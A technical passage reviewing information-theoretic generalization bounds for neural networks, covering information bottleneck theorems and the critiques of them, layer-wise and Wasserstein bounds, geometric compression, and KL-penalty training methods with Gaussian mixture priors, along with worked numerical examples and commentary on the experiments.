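Theorem 2 covers a learned encoder by counting encoders as well. The proof finds a list of about 2^I(W_e;S) encoders, up to another constant factor in the count, that contains the learned one with high probability. Here I(W_e;S) is the information that the encoder's parameters hold about the training set. Applying Theorem 1 to every encoder on the list, with δ divided among them, replaces I(X;U|Y) with

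I(X;U|Y) + I(W_e;S)

For the memorizing encoder, I(X;U|Y) is negligible, but I(W_e;S) is at least about n bits because the encoder stores a label for each of n distinct inputs. The square root is then at least 0.83 even before the constants are included, so the bound no longer contradicts the true gap of 0.5. *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (2024) uses the same kind of example, with a constant latent for all new inputs, to explain why any general bound of this type needs both terms.

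Theorem 2 holds for whichever cut between encoder and decoder gives the smallest bound. If the encoder is empty and U is just the input, I(W_e;S) is zero but I(X;U|Y) is at its maximum. Moving the cut deeper lowers I(X;U|Y), since each layer can only lose information about X, and raises I(W_e;S), since the encoder then has more parameters. If the whole network counts as the encoder, only I(W_e;S) remains.

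### Do these measures predict the gap?

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the two terms on trained networks, leaving out the constants G₁, G₂ and G₃. One experiment used 216 small networks that sorted points in the plane into five classes. The networks had noisy latents and differed in architecture, weight decay, training data and random seed. Training held an estimate of I(U;X) at about 1.5, half of what it would otherwise have reached. The researchers estimated I(W_e;S) with SWAG, which approximates the parameters' distribution by a Gaussian fitted to their values during training.

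They then measured the Pearson correlation between each quantity and the gap in loss. It was −0.029 for the number of parameters, 0.371 for I(U;X), 0.384 for I(X;U|Y), 0.021 for I(W_e;S) and 0.413 for the sum of the last two. I(U;X) could still vary because the correlations used a different estimator from the one held constant in training. These results only weakly support the combined measure. If the 216 models were independent, each coefficient would have a sampling error of about 0.06, which is more than the improvement from 0.371 to 0.413, although the errors partly cancel in a comparison because the measures share the same models. The researchers also rescaled I(W_e;S) to match the average size of I(X;U|Y) before adding the two, a step that isn't in the theorem.

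The other main experiment used 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network was trained on one of five sets of 15,000 images. The researchers measured information at five layers and, because these networks are deterministic, added noise to the latents only when measuring. The table gives the correlation of several measures with the gap in loss.

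| Measure | Pearson | Spearman (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| I(U;X), averaged over layers | 0.212 | 0.848 |
| I(X;U\|Y), minimum over layers | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| I(W;S) for the whole network | 0.292 | 0.537 |
| I(X;U\|Y) + I(W_e;S), averaged over layers | 0.278 | 0.443 |
| I(X;U\|Y) + I(W_e;S), minimum over layers | 0.851 | 0.863 |

The combined measure did best when minimized over layers, as in Theorem 2. Averaging it over layers, or measuring it only at the last hidden layer, worked much worse. But plain I(U;X), averaged over layers, ranked the networks almost as well as the best combined measure, at 0.848 against 0.863. The two were also close for the gap in error rate, at 0.741 and 0.758. The combined measure had a large advantage only in the Pearson correlation, which measures linear association. The additional term therefore made little difference here for choosing between networks, which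 requires only a ranking.

These networks had no information bottleneck penalty. In a further test on 216 small deterministic networks, adding such a penalty made I(U;X) and I(X;U|Y) worse predictors of the gap. A measure that tracks the gap across ordinary networks may therefore track it less well once a developer optimizes that measure.

### The hidden constants

Sefidgaran and colleagues raised three objections to Theorem 2 that they could not resolve. In one, they quote a rate of about √((I(X;U|Y) + 1)/n) for the gap and ask how I(W_e;S) could stay bounded as the training set grows. For the memorizing encoder, it clearly doesn't. However, Kawaguchi and colleagues give that rate for a fixed encoder, where I(W_e;S) is zero, and Theorem 2 itself includes the term. The objection therefore identifies a limit of the theorem more than a flaw in it, since the theorem guarantees a shrinking gap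 only if I(W_e;S) grows more slowly than n.

Another objection is that G₂ contains two further entropies, H(U|X,Y) and H(W_e|S). Adding them to the mutual information terms gives H(U|Y) + H(W_e), so the bound no longer depends on mutual information. If the encoder and the training algorithm are both deterministic, the extra entropies are zero and the bound is unchanged. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention H(U|X,Y) and argue that it is zero or small for typical networks.

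The difference matters when the bottleneck is noisy. In the random-bit example, flipping 10% of the bits reduces I(X;U|Y) from 0.469 to 0.211 bits but raises H(U|Y) from 0.469 to 0.680 bits. The noise should tighten the bound through the visible term, but it loosens the bound overall. Randomness in training has a similar effect, because H(W_e) includes variation between random seeds even if that variation is unrelated to the data.

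The most serious objection concerns G₃. According to Sefidgaran and colleagues, it consists of roughly 2^H(U|Y) elements, and the argument that it stays bounded seems to assume that these elements, sorted by size, decay fast enough. If they don't, G₃ may itself grow like 2^H(U|Y), and the bound would still contain the exponential that the theorem seemed to remove.

A simple example supports this concern. Let X take 65,536 equally likely values, each with a fixed but arbitrary binary label, and let the encoder pass X on unchanged. The encoder does not depend on the training data, so Theorem 1 applies. With balanced labels, I(X;U|Y) is 15 bits, and at n = 50,000 the term √(I(X;U|Y) ln 2 / n) is 0.014. But a decoder that memorizes the labels it has seen and guesses the rest has a gap of about 0.23, because 47% of new inputs were not in the training set and it guesses half of those wrong. The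 hidden constants in Theorem 1 must therefore account for a factor of about 16. A bound based on the number of possible decoders gives 0.67 for the same problem, which is loose but has no hidden constants.

The factor comes from the frequencies in the second step of the proof. The training frequency of a latent with probability p is typically off by about √(p/n). Summed over 65,536 equally common latents, these errors come to about √(65,536/n), or 1.14. The sum is far smaller if a few latents account for most of the probability, which is what the disputed assumption describes. For a fixed, finite set of latents, the constants can still stay bounded as n goes to infinity, but that doesn't help when the latents outnumber the examples, as they usually do in a deep network.

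No published reply from Kawaguchi and colleagues is known, and later papers still build on their results. *IBNorm* (2025), which proposes a normalization method for neural networks, derives a bound from the information in each layer. It treats the complexity term as equal for the two kinds of network it compares, because that term depends on the number of functions each layer could compute. But equal numbers of possible functions don't imply equal memorization, so the comparison leaves out the problem that I(W_e;S) was meant to address. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies a bound of the same form to reasoning in large language models. It keeps the encoder term and bounds it using a lemma on how training changes the parameters from their initial values.

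### Which layer limits the gap?

Theorem 2 suggests that the most informative cut lies somewhere inside the network, where I(X;U|Y) and I(W_e;S) are both moderate. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, reached a different answer by comparing the latents of training examples with those of new examples. For a cut after layer l, let U_i be the latent of training example i. Their bound on the expected gap is

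(σ√2 / n) · Σ √( I(U_i,Y_i; W_d | W_e) + D_i )

where the sum runs over the n training examples and σ is 1/2 for error rates. The term I(U_i,Y_i; W_d | W_e) measures how much the decoder's parameters depend on the latent and label of example i, once the encoder is known. D_i is the KL divergence between the distribution of that latent–label pair and the distribution of a new one, for the same encoder.

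By the data-processing inequality, this bound never increases as the cut moves deeper. It is smallest at the output layer, where no decoder remains and the bound compares output labels on training and new data. Cutting at the input gives an older bound based on I(X_i,Y_i; W), so the new bound is never worse. If every layer is one-to-one, all the cuts give the same value. For the memorizing encoder, the bound is correct but vacuous, because a training example can have the latent 1 and a new one practically never does, which makes D_i infinite.

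The bound can tighten only slightly with depth. He et al. derive it in closed form for a linear network, with a final squashing function, that separates two Gaussian clouds of points. With two-dimensional inputs and 100 training examples, the bound is 0.2836 at the input and 0.2832 at the output, for a squared loss that can be as large as 4. Almost all of the bound comes from a term that depends on the input dimension and the number of examples but not on the layer.

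He and colleagues also prove a bound based on the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. This bound stays finite even when training and new latents have no values in common. For each cut, it multiplies the Wasserstein distance between training and new latents by a factor that measures how much the later layers can stretch differences. The overall bound is the minimum over all cuts, and they call the layer where it occurs the "generalization funnel".

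Ten-layer versions of the Gaussian classifier illustrate the funnel. Their weights were scaled so that the latents became small after layer 3, 5 or 7, and the funnel moved to that layer. The product of the weight matrices was the same function of the training data in all three versions, so the predictions and the expected gap were also the same. In this example, the funnel layer is where the bound is smallest, and moving it does not affect how well the network generalizes.

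Random noise inside the network is a stronger reason to expect depth to matter. Dropout, which sets each unit of a layer to zero with probability q, multiplies the part of the bound that depends on X by 1 − q^d for a layer of d units, which is the probability that at least one unit survives. With q = 0.5, ten layers of two units reduce the information term to 5.6% of its size. But for a layer of 100 units, the factor differs from 1 by less than 10^(−30), so at ordinary widths dropout barely tightens the bound. He and colleagues also found that a deeper, narrower network generalized better in a small numerical example, but they leave open how widely that holds.

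Papers from 2026 differ on which layers they use to bound the gap. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) uses the final layer, and its bound depends on the intrinsic dimension of the latents and on a Wasserstein distance. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap increased with both the dimension and the distance between validation and test latents. Both quantities would be zero for the memorizing encoder, which maps nearly all new inputs to the same latent, so neither would reveal the memorization. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) keeps separate terms for every layer of networks that learn tasks one after another and rehearse stored examples from earlier tasks. This breaks the gap down in more detail, but the paper does not claim a tighter bound.

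*Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* applies the bottleneck to the training set rather than to each input. The algorithm computes a summary of all the training data, adds Gaussian noise to it, and fits the model using only the noisy summary and randomness independent of the data. By the data-processing inequality, the model can't contain more information about the training set than the noisy summary does, which limits memorization anywhere in the network. The experiments apply the method to a decoder on top of a frozen encoder. The resulting bound on the expected generalization gap depends on how much the summary varies across possible training sets, which the variation of the latents within a single batch does not measure.

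## Continuous latents and lossy compression

Most of the latents in the examples so far took a limited number of values. A layer of a neural network outputs real numbers, and for a typical deterministic encoder with such outputs, I(U;X) is infinite. A bound that contains I(U;X) is then vacuous, even if the network generalizes well. Lossy compression can avoid this problem because an approximate description of a real number can be short.

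### Why the mutual information is infinite

Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the encoder outputs U = X/2. Rounding U to one of 1,024 equal cells leaves 10 bits of information about X, and rounding it to one of about a million cells leaves 20 bits. The information grows without limit as the cells shrink, so I(U;X), which uses U at full precision, is infinite. It is also infinite if the encoder outputs X/1000.

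In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove that if part of the input distribution has a continuous density, I(U;X) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in an ordinary network with tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU activations. This holds even for narrow layers. A plain ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so it can discard information, and I(U;X) is sometimes finite. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has infinitely many continuous input distributions for which I(X;U|Y) is finite.

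Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so I(U;X) is finite in a real network, but the finite value is hardly more useful than an infinite one. A deterministic encoder with, say, tanh units almost always gives different inputs different latents, so I(U;X) equals H(X) whatever the weights are. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits both before and after training. Amjad and Geiger point out that the value changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing a latent. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it.

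Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, recommend noisy or rounded latents when the encoder is deterministic and continuous. They credit others with discovering that the information can be infinite, and their own main objections would apply even if it were finite.

### Mutual information ignores geometry

An invertible relabelling of the latents changes neither I(U;X) nor I(U;Y), because the old latent can be recovered from the new one. Amjad and Geiger illustrate the consequence with inputs from four separate regions, two for each class. They compare two encoders that keep the regions equally distinct and have the same I(U;X) and I(U;Y). The first puts both regions of class 0 below 1/2 and both regions of class 1 above it. The second puts one region of each class on each side of 1/2. If the regions are equally likely, a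 threshold at 1/2 recovers the label perfectly from the first latent but gives no information about it from the second.

The tangling can be much worse. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 when X is at least 0.5, and suppose the encoder cuts the interval into 1,000 strips and shuffles them. A decoder that needed one threshold before the shuffle now needs about 500. At n = 10,000, the VC formula from the section on output labels limits the gap to 0.047 for a single threshold and to 0.69 for decoders with up to 500 switches between classes. The shuffle would make no difference to a completely unrestricted decoder, which could undo it. The geometry matters because real decoders, such as a single linear layer, fit some arrangements far more easily than others.

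Kolchinsky and colleagues raise a related objection for problems in which the input determines the label. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a modified bottleneck objective. At one setting, the latents formed three clusters, one for the 1s, one for the 7s and one for the other eight digits. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. Any grouping that separates two digits and merges the other eight has I(U;X) = I(U;Y) = 0.92 bits if the ten classes are equally common. An encoder that outputs the correct label 28% of the time and a blank otherwise has the same two values, so they can't be used to tell a useful grouping of similar inputs from random forgetting.

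### Two clusters and one bit

Sefidgaran and colleagues give a small example in which lossy compression helps. Let X lie between 0 and 1, and let

- U = −1 + X/5 if X is below 0.5
- U = 1 + X/5 if X is above 0.5

All latents then fall between −1 and −0.9 or between 1.1 and 1.2. The encoder is one-to-one, so for a uniform X, I(U;X) is infinite. But one bit, which identifies the cluster, describes U approximately. If Û is the midpoint of the cluster, −0.95 or 1.15, then I(Û;X) is 1 bit, and U is at most 0.05 from Û and 0.025 away on average.

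Latents spread evenly between −1 and 1.2 would need 22 cells, or about 4.5 bits, for the same average distance. At full precision, both descriptions are infinitely long, so I(U;X) doesn't measure the difference. The clustering of latents around a few centers is called geometric compression.

### Bounding the gap of a coarser model

A short description of Û is useful only if we can use it to draw conclusions about the actual model, whose decoder receives U. Sefidgaran and colleagues connect Û to that model in three steps.

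1. Take the trained encoder and decoder, and replace the encoder with a coarser one, for example by adding noise to its parameters or its latents. Keep the decoder.
2. Bound the expected generalization gap of this coarser model.
3. Add ε, a number at least as large as the expected gap of the original model minus that of the coarser one.

The coarser model exists only in the proof. The deployed decoder still receives the original latent, which distinguishes this method from training a network with a noisy bottleneck.

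For K classes, their Theorem 4 has the form

expected gap ≤ 2√((2D + K + 2)/n) + ε

where D, the description length of the latents, is the expected KL divergence between the joint distribution of the 2n coarse latents and a symmetric prior, which may exchange latents only between examples with the same label. The two-cluster encoder makes the effect of coarsening easy to calculate. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when X is above 0.5 and the decoder places its threshold at 0. It then gives the same output label for U and Û, so ε is zero. The table uses n = 10,000 and the best prior in each case, and the calculation is only an illustration.

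| Latents in the bound | D in nats, about | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original U | 164,000 | 11.5 |
| Cluster midpoints | 0 | 0.04 |
| Cluster midpoints, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 6,490 | 2.3 |

In the first row, D is finite because the prior may depend on the 2n inputs, so it can shuffle the actual latents within each class. With a fixed Gaussian prior, D would be infinite. The bound is vacuous in both cases, but rounding the latents to the midpoints lowers it to 0.04.

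The last row shows that clusters help Theorem 4 only when they nearly coincide with the classes. The latent still takes only two values, but the cluster no longer determines the label, so D grows in proportion to n even though the true gap is still close to zero. Because this encoder is fixed in advance, we can also count the four decoders that two codes allow, which limits the gap to 0.015 with 95% probability.

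### What epsilon measures

In the theorem, ε refers to the change in the gap, and the distance between U and Û doesn't appear. A coarser model can be much less accurate without changing the gap. For example, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the two-cluster latents pushes about 15% of them across the threshold. This raises the training and test errors by the same amount, so ε stays near zero.

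Suppose instead that the labels are coin tosses and the decoder memorizes them, using the exact value of U to look up each training label. Its training error is zero and its test error is 50%, so the gap is 0.5. If the decoder gets the midpoints instead of the exact values, it can't tell training examples from new ones within a cluster. Its training error then rises to about 50% and the gap falls close to zero, so ε has to be about 0.5 to cover the difference. In general, ε covers the part of the gap that comes from details the coarse latent leaves out.

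More noise usually lowers D and raises ε. If the prior is a Gaussian of fixed width and the noise is already small, each further tenfold cut in the noise adds about 2.3 nats to D for every latent dimension of every example. A coarse encoder with a constant output has D = 0, but ε must then equal nearly the whole gap, so the theorem is almost uninformative. Sefidgaran and colleagues suggest tuning the noise level.

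A valid ε is hard to find because its definition contains the unknown gap. One safe choice adds the fraction of training inputs whose output label changes under coarsening to the same fraction for new inputs. Estimating the second fraction requires new inputs but not their true labels.

Coarsening also makes the bound depend on geometry. On its own, D with the best prior is, like mutual information, unchanged by relabelling the latents, because the prior can be relabelled with them. But coarsening merges nearby latents, and whether that changes the output depends on how the classes are arranged. In the two-cluster example, one bit per latent preserves every output label. With the 1,000 shuffled strips, rounding to a few cells would change about half of the labels, and preserving them all takes several hundred cells. Amjad and Geiger had noticed the same effect in the information bottleneck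 objective, where adding a little noise to the latent is enough to give the simpler of two arrangements a better value.

### Rounding the latents into bins

Kawaguchi and colleagues use a similar argument to keep their bounds finite. They divide the latent space into bins and compute the mutual information from the binned latent. If binning changes the loss on each example by at most C, their bounds hold for the original model after adding 2C, one C for the expected loss and one for the training loss. Larger bins lower the mutual information but raise C, so no choice of bins can make the bound arbitrarily small. Bin size has the same role as noise level in the work of Sefidgaran and colleagues.

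C is a worst case over all examples, whereas ε concerns an average. The two can differ greatly when the loss counts errors. If binning changes the prediction for even one possible input from right to wrong, C is 1 and the bound is vacuous, however rare that input is. The corollary is better suited to losses that change gradually with the latent. If moving the latent by a distance r changes the loss by at most L·r, then bins with a radius of ε/(L√n) give C = ε/√n, where ε is now a constant that sets the bin size.

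These bins shrink as the training set grows. At n = 50,000, they are √n ≈ 224 times narrower than bins of constant size, which for a 64-dimensional latent can increase the mutual information by up to 500 bits. That is still small compared with n, but there can then be far more possible latents than training examples, and in that case the disputed hidden constants in the original theorems may be large.

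### Clustering in trained networks

The same reasoning changed how researchers interpreted Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 compression experiments. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the true I(U;X) could not have fallen, because the networks were deterministic and their activation functions strictly increasing. The reported values were computed from binned latents and depended on the bin size. With small enough bins, the estimate stayed close to 8.3 nats, the entropy of the 4,096 inputs. With larger bins, it fell during training because latents from the same class moved into the same bins.

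Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit so that the mutual information could change. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, recommend these noisy networks as a reasonable stand-in for deterministic ones. On MNIST, networks with no noise and with a noise level of 0.05 each made about 50 validation errors, while one with a noise level of 0.5 made about 2,200.

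Goldfeld and colleagues showed how clustering lowers mutual information by training a single noisy tanh unit on four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where only 3 belongs to the second class. As the weight grows, the four outputs first move apart. Then the three outputs of the first class merge near −1, and I(U;X) drops at each merger. It falls from 2 bits, when all four outputs are easy to tell apart, to about 0.81 bits after the mergers. With much stronger noise, the three outputs overlap from the start, so I(U;X) only rises as the two classes separate. Whether mutual information falls therefore depends on the noise level as well as on the clustering.

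Larger networks also formed clusters. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, within-class distances separated from between-class distances in the two fully connected layers after a single pass through the data. Binning can miss such clustering in wide layers. The binned entropy of whole layers barely changed, even with only two bins per unit, because the layers had so many units that almost every image still had its own combination of bins.

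Whether clustering improves generalization is less clear. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the small network from the 2017 experiments with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal. The tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the clustered network. In the clustered network, the test loss rose late in training while two layers were still compressing. The researchers concluded that compression and generalization "may not be causally related". The comparison shows that a network can do well without tight clusters, but the penalty may have improved accuracy in some other way and hidden a benefit from clustering.

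In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed the literature and found both supporting and conflicting evidence for a causal link between compression and generalization. He found that the compression in these experiments was often geometric and not necessarily a fall in information. Sefidgaran and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim, that experiments tie the generalization gap to geometric compression and not to I(U;X). But the work they cite for this is about the information dimension of stochastic processes. They probably meant to cite Geiger's review, which is more cautious.

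Recent studies mostly measure quantities related to clustering, rather than clustering itself. For example, *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* linked intrinsic dimension to the generalization gap. But latents can have a low dimension without forming clusters, and a correlation across networks doesn't establish causation.

Training networks to form clusters is a more direct test. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) did roughly this in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, using a penalty that pulls latents toward learned centers. Their penalty outperformed a standard bottleneck penalty on several image datasets, but like the orthonormality penalty, it changes more than the clustering, because it also differs from the standard penalty in how strongly it restricts the latents.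 So far, clustering has accompanied good generalization in some networks, but these experiments don't establish that it causes a smaller generalization gap.

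## Training penalties derived from the bounds

Several methods, including the one that pulls latents toward learned centers, penalize the KL divergence between the latents and a prior in the training loss. They differ mainly in their choice of prior. The oldest method comes from the information bottleneck objective and uses one fixed prior for all inputs. Later methods come from a bound on the generalization gap and learn a prior for each class.

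### The variational information bottleneck

A developer usually can't train an encoder directly on I(U;Y) − β I(U;X), because both terms depend on unknown distributions. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each term with a bound that a network can compute.

The decoder gives a lower bound on I(U;Y). If q(y|u) is the probability that the decoder assigns to label y given u, the average of −ln q(Y|U) is at least the uncertainty about the label that remains once U is known. This average is the cross-entropy loss, so lowering it raises the bound.

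I(U;X) is the average KL divergence between the latent distribution for a single input and P_U, the distribution of latents over all inputs. P_U is hard to compute, so Alemi and colleagues put a fixed prior r in its place. The average then becomes

I(U;X) + D(P_U‖r)

which is an upper bound on I(U;X) because a KL divergence is never negative. The training loss for example i is therefore

−ln q(y_i|u_i) + β · D(P(U|x_i)‖r)

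averaged over the training set. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate, and the latent is μ plus σ times standard normal noise. Since the noise does not depend on the network's parameters, gradients can pass through μ and σ as usual. With a standard normal prior, the penalty for one coordinate is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For a coordinate with mean 2 and variance 0.25, the penalty is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 2.32 nats, of which the mean contributes 2. Training can lower the penalty by moving the mean toward 0 or raising the variance toward 1. The penalty reaches zero when the coordinate is pure noise and carries no information.

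The penalty can be much larger than the information it is meant to limit. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the latent has variance 0.25 for every input, with mean −2 in one class and 2 in the other. The latent identifies only the class, so I(U;X) is at most 0.69 nats, but the penalty is 2.32 nats. The remaining 1.63 nats come from the mismatch between P_U and the prior. The penalty pushes the two classes together even though the distance between them adds almost no information.

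Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 256 latent coordinates and a linear decoder. At β = 0.001 the test error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% for one with dropout. That is 25 fewer errors than the ordinary network made on the 10,000 test images. A penalty on overconfident predictions gave an error of 1.17% in the paper that proposed it, but 1.36% when Alemi and colleagues ran it with slightly different settings.

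The error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01. The latent then held less than 3.3 bits about the image, which is too little to tell ten classes apart. When β was very small, training shrank the noise almost to zero and the network overfitted. The best results came in between, where the penalty was roughly 10 to 100 bits per image.

### A separate prior for each class

Later methods often learn the prior. For example, *InfoCons* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty with a learnable prior to find the parts of a 3D point cloud that matter most to a classifier. But a single learned prior still has to cover every class.

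Theorem 4 of Sefidgaran and colleagues, the bound for coarse latents, allows more freedom in choosing the prior. The prior only has to stay the same under swaps of latents between examples with the same label, so it can differ from label to label. In 2023, they used this to give each label several Gaussian priors, five in their main experiment. After every training step, a moving average shifts the means and variances of these Gaussians slightly toward the current latents.

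The table recomputes the penalty for the coordinate with mean 2 and variance 0.25. It is an illustrative calculation.

| Prior for the example's class | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.32 |
| Center at 2, variance 1 | 0.32 |
| Center at 2, variance 0.25 | 0 |

Moving the center to 2 removes the contribution of the mean. The remaining 0.32 nats come from the difference in variance, and they disappear once training fits the prior's variance too. In the two-class example, the penalty can therefore fall to zero while the classes stay far apart.

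This also changes what the penalty limits. With the best possible prior for each class, the average penalty equals I(X;U|Y), the term in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, instead of I(U;X). Sefidgaran and colleagues point out a connection to the conditional bottleneck that Ian Fischer proposed in 2020.

On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder and a linear decoder, the class-dependent priors improved accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points over the standard normal prior, averaged over five runs. The researchers tried the penalty on the latents and on noisy copies of them, and gave the decoder the clean latents in both cases.

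### Fitting a Gaussian mixture during training

If the latent for each example is Gaussian, the best single prior for a class is a mixture with one Gaussian per example, because the distribution with the smallest total KL divergence from a set of distributions is their average. Sefidgaran and colleagues (2025) approximate this mixture with M Gaussian components per class, using M = 20 in their experiments.

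They choose the initial centers much as the k-means++ clustering algorithm does. The first center is the latent mean of a random example, and each later one is more likely to come from an example far from the centers already chosen. All components start with equal weight. Let α_m be the weight of component m in a class, and D_im the KL divergence from the latent distribution of example i to that component. Each training step works on a small batch of examples as follows.

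1. Compute the responsibilities, γ_im = α_m e^(−D_im) / Σ_k α_k e^(−D_ik). They add up to 1 for each example and measure how well each component of its class accounts for its latent.
2. For each component, average the latent means of the examples in its class, weighted by their responsibilities. This gives a target for the center.
3. Average σ_i² + (μ_i − μ_m)² with the same weights, separately for each coordinate. This gives a target for the variance, which covers both the noise in each latent and the spread of the latents around the center.
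4. Divide the component's total responsibility by the number of examples of that class in the batch. This gives a target for its weight.
5. Move each parameter a small part of the way to its target: 1% for centers and weights, and 0.05% for variances. The method can also add a little random noise to the centers and variances, to make the prior less dependent on the training data.

The penalty for example i is

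−ln Σ_m α_m e^(−D_im)

and training adds it to the cross-entropy loss with weight β. The procedure resembles the expectation–maximization algorithm, a standard way to fit mixtures. However, that algorithm fits fixed points, whereas here each example is a whole distribution that moves as the encoder learns.

Suppose the class of the example coordinate has two equally weighted components with variance 1, centered at 2 and −1. The divergences are 0.32 and 4.82 nats, so the first component has 98.9% of the responsibility. The penalty is 1.00 nats, which exceeds 0.32 by about ln 2, the information needed to identify one of two equally likely components.

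Identifying the component adds to the penalty once per example, not once per coordinate, so it matters little in a larger latent. With 64 coordinates like this one, the standard normal prior gives a penalty of 148 nats. A mixture of 20 well-separated components, one of which has the right center and variance 1, gives 23.4 nats, of which only 3.0 come from identifying the component.

The KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no exact formula, and the penalty above is an upper bound on it. In the experiments, Sefidgaran and colleagues averaged this upper bound with a lower bound, because earlier work on mixtures had found such averages more accurate.

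### The resemblance to attention

The experiments also used a lossy version of the penalty, which adds noise of variance √d/2 to each of the d latent coordinates before comparing them with the prior. At d = 64 the variance is 4, so a latent mean 2 units from its center adds 0.5 nats per coordinate to the penalty, compared with 2 nats under a component of variance 1. Sefidgaran and colleagues report that the version without this noise beat both older penalties but did worse than the lossy one.

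With the added noise, the responsibilities depend on the squared distance between μ_i and μ_m divided by √d. Expanding the square gives three terms. The squared length of μ_i is the same for every component and cancels. If the centers all have the same length and the variances are fixed, only the dot product still differs between components, and

γ_im ∝ α_m · exp(2⟨μ_i, μ_m⟩/√d)

(The paper omits the factor of 2, and the omission would be correct if the noise variance were √d.) Attention in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, also takes dot products between a query and a set of keys, scales them by √d and turns them into weights that add up to 1. Here the latent mean acts as the query and the centers as the keys.

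Unlike a transformer, this method has no learned projections, and it uses the weights to move the centers rather than to compute a new value for each query. The resemblance between the two follows from the choice of Gaussian noise and does not by itself explain why the penalty improves accuracy.

### Results and the choice of β

Sefidgaran and colleagues compared the three penalties on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, USPS (handwritten digits) and INTEL (six types of landscape). One encoder was a small network with four convolutional layers, and the other was ResNet18, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The latent had 64 coordinates and the decoder was linear. They trained each model for 200 passes through the data, five times for each value of β they tried between zero and one. The table gives each method's test accuracy in percent at its best β, averaged over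 the five runs.

| Encoder and dataset | No penalty | Standard normal prior | Class-dependent prior | Gaussian mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Small network, USPS | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| Small network, INTEL | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

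The methods rank in the same order in every row. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, training with the mixture prior gives about 18% fewer errors than training without a penalty. Choosing β separately for each method is reasonable because the penalties differ so much in size that the same β would restrict the latents far more under one prior than under another.

But the researchers appear to have chosen β on the test data. They report the "best achieved average test accuracy" for each penalty and mention no validation set in their description of the training procedure. Choosing β this way favors every penalty over the baseline, which has no β to choose. If the values tried included zero, a penalty could hardly do worse than the baseline.

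As a rough calculation, suppose ten values of β were equally good and random variation between training runs gave each five-run average an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the ten would then look about 0.5 points better than it was. That is as large as the advantage of the standard normal prior over no penalty in four of the five rows, so those differences are weak evidence. The mixture prior's gains of 6.9 and 4.3 points on the first and last rows are much larger.

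The mixture method also has more settings to tune, including the number of components, the three update rates and the amount of noise. The paper lists most of their values but does not explain how they were chosen. The baselines are also fairly weak. ResNet18 can exceed 90% on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation, so it is unclear how much the penalty would improve a well-tuned model.

The class-dependent prior beat the standard normal prior by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, which agrees with the 2.5-point gain from 2023. However, the same three researchers ran both experiments. Their code is public, so another group could repeat the comparison with β chosen on validation data, which would be stronger evidence than more results of this kind.

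### How far the theorem covers the penalty

Only the n training examples are available during training, so the penalty leaves out the ghost half of the description length D. It can therefore miss memorization. Suppose the memorizing encoder from the section on mutual information maps each training input to the center of its class, −2 or 2, and every new input to −2, always with variance 0.25. The learned prior will match the training latents exactly, so the penalty will be zero. A perfect encoder would have the same penalty and training error.

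The difference would show up in the ghost half, where every new input from the second class adds 32 nats under the learned prior. A symmetric prior can't be fitted to the training latents alone, and even the best one gives a D of about 0.69 nats per training example. The bound is then vacuous, as expected for a model with a gap of 0.5. Sefidgaran and colleagues suggest that the moving average partly reproduces the effect of ghost data, but it averages only over training examples, so it has no information about how the encoder treats new inputs. A developer could check for this problem by comparing the penalty on the training set with the penalty on held-out labeled examples.

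Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that the learned prior is also only roughly symmetric, and they prove two extensions of the theorem for such priors. One requires differential privacy, which here means that replacing one training example changes the probability of any resulting prior by at most a factor of e^p. The bound on h_D, the distance between training and ghost error rates, then grows by p²/2 plus a smaller term. h_D is at most 1.39 nats, and at n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound grows by 0.006 for p = 0.1 but by 0.51 for p = 1.

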